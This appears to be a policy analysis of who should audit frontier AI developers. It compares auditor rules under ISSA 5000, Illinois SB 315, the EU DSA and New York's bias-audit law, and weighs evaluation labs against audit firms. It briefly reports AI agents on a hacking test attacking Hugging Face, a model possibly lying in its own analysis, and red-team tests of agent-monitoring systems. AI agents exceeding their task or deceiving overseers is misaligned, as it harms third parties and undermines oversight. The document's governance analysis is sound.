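The comparison below sets each text's conditions for outside checkers against those in ISSA 5000. It leaves out the three later US bills, which rely more on the government.

| Text | Competence | Ethics and independence | Quality management | Authority that checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSA 5000 (sustainability) | Assurance skills and enough subject knowledge, as judged by the firm | IESSA or rules at least as demanding | ISQM 1 or rules at least as demanding | Must approve any alternative rules; inspection depends on national law |
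| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", with experience of hiring safety experts | No financial interest; no fee that depends on the result; conflicts disclosed | Missing, unless "generally accepted auditing standards" brings it in | Missing |
| White House accord | Missing | "Independent", without further rules | Missing | Missing |
| Great American AI Act draft | The Director must find the applicant's methods adequate | Independence from the whole AI industry; funding disclosed | Partial: methods kept up to date and staff checked for conflicts | CAISI's Director grants and revokes licences |
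| EU Code of Practice | Knowledge of the risk and experience of testing models | Independence from the developer | Missing, apart from information security | Partial: the AI Office sees the developer's reasons for its choice |
| EU notified bodies (high-risk systems only) | Required for each kind of system | Impartiality; no consultancy for the companies assessed | Required | A national authority approves and monitors them |

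The texts most often lack a quality management requirement and an authority that checks the auditors. The Illinois text and the White House accord have no such authority, and neither they nor the EU code clearly requires quality management. All of the texts include some form of independence condition, and all but the accord include a condition on competence.

A firm can make up for some of this voluntarily. An Illinois auditor that worked under ISAE 3000 or the Yellow Book would need a system for managing quality, because those standards require one. But a developer might well be within the law if it chose a cheaper firm that had no such system and nobody outside the audit team to review its conclusion. The state would learn of the choice only when it received the redacted report.

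## What happened when audits of technology companies were open to any competent firm?

The EU opened audits of large online platforms to any firm with suitable expertise, and the platforms mostly hired Big Four accounting firms. New York City let almost any independent party audit hiring software, but few employers published an audit. Most of the failures in both places had more to do with vague criteria, narrow scope and weak enforcement than with the auditors' profession. The clearest exception is that several accounting firms in Europe, following shared guidance, gave no conclusion on matters the regulator was investigating.

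### Who may audit a platform in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest tier covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) notes that designation is based on size and brings a duty to undergo independent audits. Every year, the platform hires and pays an auditor to check whether it met its duties under the Act. These duties range from answering users' complaints to assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

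Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the conditions for the auditor. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit, and its fee may not depend on the result. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. It must have proven expertise in risk management and proven technical competence. It must also have proven objectivity and professional ethics, based in particular on "codes of practice or appropriate standards". The Act does not say which codes, so an accountant could cite the IESBA code and a certifier could cite ISO rules. No authority has to find that the two are equally demanding.

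No public body licenses these auditors, so each platform must check that its own auditor qualifies. The German think tank SNV complained in *Auditing platforms under the DSA* that the draft rules didn't make clear how to judge independence. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two groups that investigate algorithms, asked in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* who would audit the auditors.

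The European Commission's detailed rules, set out in a delegated regulation, let a platform hire a consortium, and let an auditor subcontract some of the work. Each firm must be independent, but the firms can meet the expertise condition jointly. An accounting firm could therefore work with a laboratory that tests algorithms, and neither would need the other's skills.

According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the regulation requires auditors to reach reasonable assurance on each obligation, and requires the platform to give them access to data, staff, premises and computer systems, including algorithms. The conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to report on its response. In that report, it may reject a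 recommendation if it justifies an alternative.

But the Commission did not set benchmarks for compliance. The Act requires a platform to act "promptly" or to take "effective" measures against a risk, and the auditor has to decide what those words mean in practice. Large audit firms objected during the consultation that this would make audits hard to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. Some respondents also thought reasonable assurance was too high a level to require without agreed criteria.

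### Three rounds of audits

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* attributes 17 of the 19 reports to EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok. EY produced the other ten of the 17, including those on Apple's, Google's and Meta's services, though Zornetta counts nine for EY. FTI Consulting, a business consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, a technical firm specialising in AI, audited Wikipedia. Most of the accounting firms' reports followed ISAE 3000, but FTI's and Holistic AI's did not.

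The results below come mainly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms it covers, but anyone can check its counts against the public reports.

| Round | Reports | Auditors | Overall opinions | Conclusions on single obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | EY 10, Deloitte 4, KPMG 3, FTI 1, Holistic AI 1 | 16 negative | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
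| 2025 | 23 | 17 of the first 19 services kept their auditor; X moved to BDO, and AliExpress also changed | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments, 1 positive, 2 without an opinion | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |
| 2026 | Not all published by 1 December | FTI again audited Pornhub | No full count yet | No full count yet |

One late notice to users can lead to the same overall opinion as a complete failure to assess risks, so the overall opinions are not very informative, even though they sound alarming. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, and they improved in the second year. Part of that improvement may not be real, because KPMG's percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. An auditor who declines to judge a difficult obligation can therefore raise the share of positive conclusions.

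*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that in the third round most companies now compared their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

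### What the auditors did not examine

Holznagel read most of the first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretations. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the Act as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. For example, Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one within 72 hours, so EY checked whether Facebook met a standard the company had set itself. Holznagel accepts that the regulation is ambiguous here but also blames the auditors, because the Act requires them to assess compliance with the law.

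Auditors also did little to test the algorithms that choose what users see. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors had checked three duties involving algorithms in four first-round reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY accepted the ages users had given Meta as meeting this standard. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but the public report gave no accuracy figure. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had properly altered its recommendations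 throughout the year. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits, while EY gave YouTube and Meta positive conclusions on checks that were no easier.

Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing. The pattern is still worrying, because an auditor that discloses weak evidence makes its client look worse than one that says nothing about it.

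One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users, let them browse, and record what the platform shows them. An auditor could set up some accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and others that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each receives. This would test the outcome directly, and it requires skills closer to an evaluation lab's than an accountant's.

Auditors found failures more often when a duty was concrete. In the second round, 43% of services got a negative conclusion on whether they promptly told people their decisions on reported content and how to challenge them. Only 9% got a negative conclusion on whether they had taken proper measures against systemic risks, though only 30% got a fully positive one. No service got a negative conclusion on its recommendation systems.

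Auditors left the most serious gaps deliberately. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, advised its members that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on an obligation while the Commission was investigating the platform over it, because the Commission might hold evidence that the auditor had not seen. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit for this reason, and AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no opinion on their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

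AliExpress is an example of the problems such a gap can hide. The Commission later fined the company €550 million. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* reports that the Commission found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that sellers could easily get around its checks by listing products in the wrong category. An auditor with full access might have found at least the second problem by testing the checks with a miscategorized product.

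The Commission has said little in public about the quality of the audits. The Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for common risks, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). But by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation, which Albert regards as a free pass.

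### Did the kind of auditor matter?

X offers the best comparison because two kinds of firm audited it in consecutive years. FTI Consulting's first audit ran from March to August 2024 (*TIUC DSA Audit Report*, 2024). Although the Commission was already investigating X, FTI gave its conclusions, and it was the only auditor in that round to reach negative ones on systemic risk. For example, X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on matters under investigation.

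The change from negative conclusions to none probably reflects the accounting firms' shared guidance rather than better risk management at X, which had rejected the recommendations. So it mattered who did the audit, and that X could choose its auditor. Nothing in Article 37 stops a platform from dismissing a critical auditor, even during a regulator's investigation.

FTI was not stricter on everything. It found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, although the Commission had already charged X with failing to do so. Holistic AI's record is also uneven. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, but it had the largest share of them a year later, apparently with the same auditor. KPMG's method may exaggerate that share, because Holistic AI gave one conclusion per article of the Act and KPMG counted it once for every obligation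 in the article.

This evidence comes from two firms and a handful of clients, and X may have complied less than other platforms. As in the studies of sustainability assurance, it is hard to separate the choice of provider from the quality of the client. Accounting firms also differed from one another, as KPMG's frankness about TikTok shows. The audits do show that an open rule brought in few new firms. Many of the large accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*.

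### New York's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped to build, use or distribute the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They do not require auditors to have qualifications or experience, follow a code of ethics or maintain a quality management system, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a register of them.

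The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios", which compare how often a tool selects people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for women is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor also need not check whether the tool picks good employees or disadvantages older or disabled people.

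For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines a decision, for example because its score outweighs every other factor, and the employer judges whether it does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that a recruiter's involvement exempts it, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

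For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who worked under the law. They found that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The loose definition of an auditor therefore caused confusion, but a stricter definition would not have affected employers that never hired an auditor.

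In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Better-qualified bias auditors would not have changed that result, because the failure was in the department's enforcement.

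### Sorting the causes

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's competence | Expertise in risk management and technical matters | No requirement |
| Auditor's independence | Limits on related services, fees and length of service | No role in the tool; no job with or financial interest in employer or vendor |
| Ethics and quality rules | Adherence to codes or standards, none named | None |
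| Criteria | Broad legal duties without benchmarks | A set formula without a pass mark |
| Who decides that an audit is due | The Commission | The employer |
| Who supervises auditors | Nobody directly | Nobody |
| Who supervises companies | The Commission, with very large fines | A city department, with fines of at most $1,500 per violation |

In New York, the low number of audits is due mainly to scope and enforcement. In the EU, every designated service knows it must be audited, and nearly all have published reports, although those from Temu and XNXX are missing from the second round. The problems in Europe are in how the audits were done. Because the criteria were vague, auditors borrowed the platforms' definitions. Auditors from another profession would have faced the same vague criteria, although FTI at least used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. The accounting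 firms refused to give conclusions during investigations out of their own caution, and the Commission could have ended this with a clear instruction. The limited testing of algorithms is probably due to both the rules and the firms' background, since the rules let auditors decide how far to test and most of the firms came from a tradition of inspecting documents.

### How close these cases are to a frontier developer

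The European audits are the closer parallel to audits of frontier AI developers. A platform assesses its own risks, chooses its own measures against them and pays an auditor to check. Similarly, a frontier developer writes its own safety framework and, under Illinois's SB 315, will pay an auditor to check whether it follows that framework. Both kinds of company run systems that change during the year, and both would have to show the auditor confidential material. If frontier audits turn out like the European ones, a large accounting firm will check the developer's documents against the developer's own definitions and disclaim any opinion on how the model behaves.

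Researchers can test a platform from outside with dummy accounts, but nobody outside an AI developer can test a model that only its staff use. However, evaluation labs already test frontier models for a living, while the platforms had little experience of hiring specialists when their first audits were due.

Audits under Local Law 144 are much less like frontier audits, because they cover one statistic at thousands of employers. Illinois avoids that law's worst flaw by using computing power and revenue to define which developers need an audit, which leaves developers little room to exempt themselves. But neither Illinois nor New York supervises auditors. A regulator that waits for complaints would learn even less about a frontier developer than about an employer, because the public cannot see how a company handles its unreleased models.

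OpenAI will soon become a frontier developer directly subject to the European rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). It will then need an auditor under Article 37. EY has audited Google and Meta, which signed the White House accord alongside OpenAI, under the DSA since the first round.

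## Could evaluation labs and audit firms meet the same tests of independence and quality?

Neither evaluation labs nor audit firms would pass every test today. METR takes no fees from the developers it assesses, but it depends on them for access and has let them redact its reports. The big audit firms have stricter rules and far more staff, but some of them sell AI developers' products. Both labs and firms could pass most of the tests by changing their own practices and contracts. The tests of inspection and liability are harder to pass because they depend on regulators, accreditors and laws that don't yet exist.

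The White House accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who runs the certifier Schellman, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and face independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. These conditions closely match the accredited AI assurance that Schellman already sells, so the firm could benefit from them. She is still right about the gap, and the tests used in sustainability assurance are an obvious way to fill it.

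### Fees, free credits and alliances

The accountants' rules allow the client to pay, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and the firm doesn't rely too heavily on one client. Evaluation labs have chosen three different arrangements. METR is funded mostly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks for a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses the funding in its public reports.

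A lab that charges for evaluations could easily exceed the accountants' limit on fees from one client. If the six companies that signed the accord supplied equal shares of a lab's income, each would supply almost 17%, and the limit for public interest entities is 15% over five years. A Big Four network has so many other clients that the limit would hardly affect it. A lab could find other customers, such as governments, or a regulator could set a limit that suits a market with very few buyers.

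Developers could also pool their money. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a shared AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would help start. This would stop an evaluation lab's income from depending on one client's goodwill, but only if someone other than the developers chose which evaluators got the work.

METR avoids the fee problem but accepts free computing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Using credits to examine the client's own agents seems harmless, since a financial auditor doesn't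 pay to enter a client's warehouse either. But METR also uses free access from developers for its general research and engineering. An accountant would probably treat that as a gift, and the profession's code allows only trivial gifts. METR could pay for the access it uses for general work, or at least publish the value of each company's contribution.

Donors may have a financial interest in the companies being evaluated. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind that fund, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. A donor's shares are a much weaker influence than a client's fee, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But an assurance provider that depends on donations needs a rule about donors'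 investments, and the accountants' code was written for firms funded by fees.

Audit firms have a different problem because they make money alongside developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. In 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff and train specialists to help clients use it. The accountants' code usually lets a firm buy a client's product on normal terms, but forbids a close business relationship unless it is insignificant to both sides. If these alliances continue, PwC would probably have to turn down an engagement to assure OpenAI's safety claims, and Deloitte one to assure Anthropic's. The code doesn't automatically apply to Accenture, which isn't an accounting firm. Accenture set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and has since become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

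Auditing a developer's accounts poses a milder problem. EY audits Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and PwC audits Nvidia. The accountants' rules don't treat this as a conflict, and they already bar a listed company's auditor from business alliances with it. But EY could lose a valuable audit contract if it gave Google an adverse opinion on safety. Developers also have few firms to choose from. One of the Big Four might sell a developer's models, another might advise it, and a third might already audit its accounts.

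### Checking one's own work

Desai's main example of a conflict is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then judges whether they work. METR comes close to this in one respect. It prototyped the idea of tying a company's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and many developers later adopted policies built on it. But publishing a general idea is not consultancy, and an Illinois auditor would only have to say whether a company had kept to its own framework. The conflict would be more serious under the draft federal scheme for licensed verifiers, because a verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

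METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents by trying to defeat them, and it used its findings on Anthropic's system in its risk report on four developers. Looking for weaknesses in a monitoring system is ordinary testing, but a self-review threat would arise if METR told a company how to fix a weakness and later gave an opinion on the fix. An evaluation lab can avoid this by reporting weaknesses without designing the fixes, or by leaving the later opinion to someone else.

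Outsiders can't easily tell how much advice audit firms have given developers about safety controls. A US listed company must publish what it pays its financial auditor for other services, but not what it pays other firms for consulting. Google's investors can see how much the company pays EY, its auditor, for consulting, but not how much it pays Deloitte. A developer could address this by publishing a list of its contracts with a firm before hiring that firm to assure a safety claim.

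Certifiers face a less obvious version of the problem. Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system in 2025. The ISO rules' ban on consultancy probably wouldn't prevent Schellman from also examining Anthropic's controls under the accord, because certifying a system doesn't count as designing it. But if Schellman found serious failings, readers would ask why it had granted the certificate, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

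### Family ties and former colleagues

The dispute over METR's personal ties became public in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government official who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. METR's spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR has also said that it takes no funding from frontier labs.

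METR's answer about timing is relevant but incomplete. METR published its findings on 26 August, and Christiano's appointment was public about two weeks later. The important date for the investigation's independence is when he and OpenAI began to discuss the post, and METR's answer, as Curi reports it, doesn't include that date.

The position on future work is clearer. Christiano also joins the board committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Under the accountants' code, a person cannot be on the assurance team if their spouse is a director of the client, but the rest of the firm can do the work. METR could apply the same rule to its assessments of OpenAI. It would lose an experienced investigator for those assessments but could still do them.

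METR also has older links to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Wikipedia's *METR* traces it to a research centre that Christiano founded. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good argument for hiring them, because someone who has trained frontier models is more likely to notice when a test understates what a model can do.

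It is a weaker argument for letting them assess their former employers straight away. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A recruit from Anthropic could spend the first year testing models from Google and OpenAI. The evaluation lab would lose something, because the recruit knows Anthropic best, but it would still benefit from most of the recruit's skill. Conflicts over shares are simpler to handle. Former employees may own stock worth many years of salary at an evaluation lab, and Apollo already removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it.

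Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI. Such beliefs would be more likely to make METR too harsh on developers, whereas ties of marriage and employment would be more likely to make it too lenient. The accountants' code requires objectivity but has no test for opinions, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. Readers are better protected if a lab publishes its methods and enough data for a sceptic to repeat the analysis.

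Large audit firms can handle personal ties more easily than small evaluation labs. Their staff routinely declare investments and family connections, and a firm with hundreds of thousands of people can nearly always replace someone who has a conflict. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. It could work around two or three conflicts, but probably not ten.

### What the developer can keep out of a report

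In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and questions that METR would cover. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

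OpenAI also chose the first batches of evidence. METR began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and soon had about 285, which later turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for more, and OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for this, particularly since METR had offered to publish using the smaller set, with a warning. But a financial auditor would expect to choose the sample from the start, because a client's selection may leave out the worst cases.

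Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the text of METR's pilot report on them, an improvement on some earlier agreements. However, a company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. By contrast, a US listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor.

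METR is unusually open about how these arrangements affect its work. In the pilot, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff were aware that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and METR says this affected some judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions in both reports. METR depends on OpenAI's permission rather than its money, so a fee limit doesn't reduce that dependence.

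Other practices give evaluation labs more control. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but not redact results to hide a poor performance, and it publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model would sabotage the company's work, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions. It asked, among other things, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good and whether they were reasonably balanced against the public's interest, while readers of a SOC 2 report get no such commentary.

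Audit firms write their own conclusions and would not normally let a client edit them. But the client can still narrow the engagement, as Meta did when its contract with EY excluded legal interpretations, or replace a firm that criticizes it, as X did. Evaluation labs and audit firms would both come closer to meeting the tests if contracts let the assurance provider choose its evidence, required public notice when either party ended the work early, and sent disputes over redactions to an independent person.

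### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside checker also needs the developer's staff to be willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust", but gave no further details.

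The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

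Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose something that company policy forbids sharing. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without seeing the policy and the messages. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to say less to METR, and the researchers feared that open disagreement about safety would suffer in the same way.

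The law protects conversations with financial auditors better than conversations with private evaluators of AI systems. US rules forbid a listed company's directors and officers to coerce or mislead its auditor, and ISSA 5000 requires the client to agree to give the assurance provider access to staff. Illinois's AI law doesn't expressly mention interviews. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but doesn't clearly protect those who talk to a private evaluator. A contract could provide some of the missing protection by stating which employees may speak, what they may share, and that the company will not punish them for answering within those limits.

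### Quality review

METR's investigators couldn't read all the Hugging Face evidence themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. An accountant would call this an extreme case of letting the client's staff check the client's records.

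METR's records of the work were also incomplete. Its description of its early searches ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall", and it could not recheck some findings after leaving OpenAI's premises. These records would probably not meet ISSA 5000's requirements. METR disclosed these weaknesses itself, and without AI help it could not have examined so much material in the time it had. It could improve by using another developer's model for part of the analysis, logging every search, and leaving a sealed file on the client's premises for a later reviewer.

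Apollo's published norms encourage peer review, and SecureBio promises to publish corrections. Neither document requires someone outside the team to approve the main judgements before a report goes out. A lab could add such a review at fairly low cost, perhaps by exchanging reviewers with another lab, if developers let the reviewer see confidential material.

Audit firms already have quality systems, but these don't guarantee good work. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found that auditors had given an opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed. The rate was 20% for the Big Four, down from 26% a year earlier. The regulator picks many files because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Ethics rules have also failed. In 2022, EY paid $100 million to settle US charges that included staff cheating on ethics exams. These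 failures happened in financial auditing, where the methods are decades old, so a firm's quality system is weak evidence that it would do well on its first AI safety engagement.

### Inspection and liability

The public knows about many of the failures at audit firms because inspectors looked for them. No comparable body inspects evaluation labs. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for access, conflicts and transparency that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Readers can compare a lab's conduct with the standard, but SecureBio's account describes no outside check on whether it complies.

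Audit firms would have an advantage here, though a smaller one than their reputation suggests. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies, not opinions on AI safety. If an American accounting firm assured a safety claim under its profession's attestation standards, it would normally fall under the AICPA's peer review programme, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of its work every three years. The reviewer might know no more about frontier models than the firm under review. Accreditors also visit certifiers, but to review their work on management-system certificates, not opinions on whether a model is safe.

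Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with specialist endorsements, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR and Apollo, which would themselves be subject to inspection. An inspector of AI audits would need to keep secret which files it plans to check. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle US charges that former senior staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. The inspector would also have to compete with developers and labs for the few people who can judge the work.

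Liability gives a provider another reason to be careful. Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue a financial auditor for negligence, and large firms have enough insurance and assets to make a claim worthwhile. A small nonprofit has much less money to lose, though a bad report could end its access and its donations. Fear of lawsuits can also make a firm timid, which is one suspected reason large accounting firms gave no conclusions on EU platforms under investigation. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices. Legislators would first need a set of recognised practices, and they would have to decide who may sue when a safety opinion is careless.

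### Which side passes which test

These verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above. They describe the best-documented labs and the largest firms, so a particular provider may do better or worse.

| Test | Evaluation labs | Audit and certification firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and funding | METR passes on fees. It could pass fully by paying for the computing it uses in its own research and disclosing donors' stakes in developers. Labs that charge need more customers or a different fee limit. | Large firms pass on dependence. They could pass fully by declining clients whose products they sell. |
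| Self-review | Could pass by keeping advice and assurance apart. | Could pass by doing the same and disclosing past consulting for the developer. |
| Personal and employment ties | Could pass with cooling-off periods, a ban on shares and firm rules on relatives. | Pass now on their rules and staff numbers. |
| Control over publication | Could pass if contracts ended silent withdrawal and let an independent person settle disputed redactions. | Pass on writing their own conclusions. Could pass fully if clients agreed to publish them and not to narrow the scope misleadingly. |
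| Quality review | Could pass with complete files and a reviewer from outside the team. | Pass on having a system. Could pass in practice by adding reviewers who understand frontier models. |
| Outside inspection | Fail until an inspectorate or accreditation scheme exists. | Pass in part, but also need inspectors with AI expertise. |
| Liability | Need a law that defines their duties, and insurance to match. | Have insurance and assets, but need the same law. |

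## Should AI safety assurance be open to evaluation labs and technical firms as well as audit firms?

AI safety assurance should be open to evaluation labs and technical firms as well as audit firms, on certain conditions. Admitting only audit firms would limit signing to firms that can't yet judge the tests behind the most important claims. But open entry solves less than its supporters hope, because the developer usually still picks the provider, and there is no agreement on how safe a model must be. A full safety report needs the skills of both kinds of firm, and deciding which should be responsible for the result is harder than deciding which to admit.

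### Five designs

No prominent proposal of 2026 would give AI safety assurance to accountants alone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several types of proposal, including licensed verifiers, a single testing body, government approval and evaluators placed inside companies, and none depends on the assessor's profession. Desai comes closest to arguing for one profession, citing the decades that assurance firms have spent developing standards for competence, independence and quality. But she wants minimum qualifications for assessors and would not reserve the work for one profession. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, a US government document, PwC asked for even less, only that companies disclose any third-party assurance or explain that they had none.

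It is still easy to argue that only audit firms should assure AI safety claims, and Australia accepted a version of that argument for climate reports. Audit firms already have an ethics code, a disciplinary process and insurance, so a government could require safety assurance without first building an institution. But they would have to hire or borrow nearly all the people they need to assess what a model can do.

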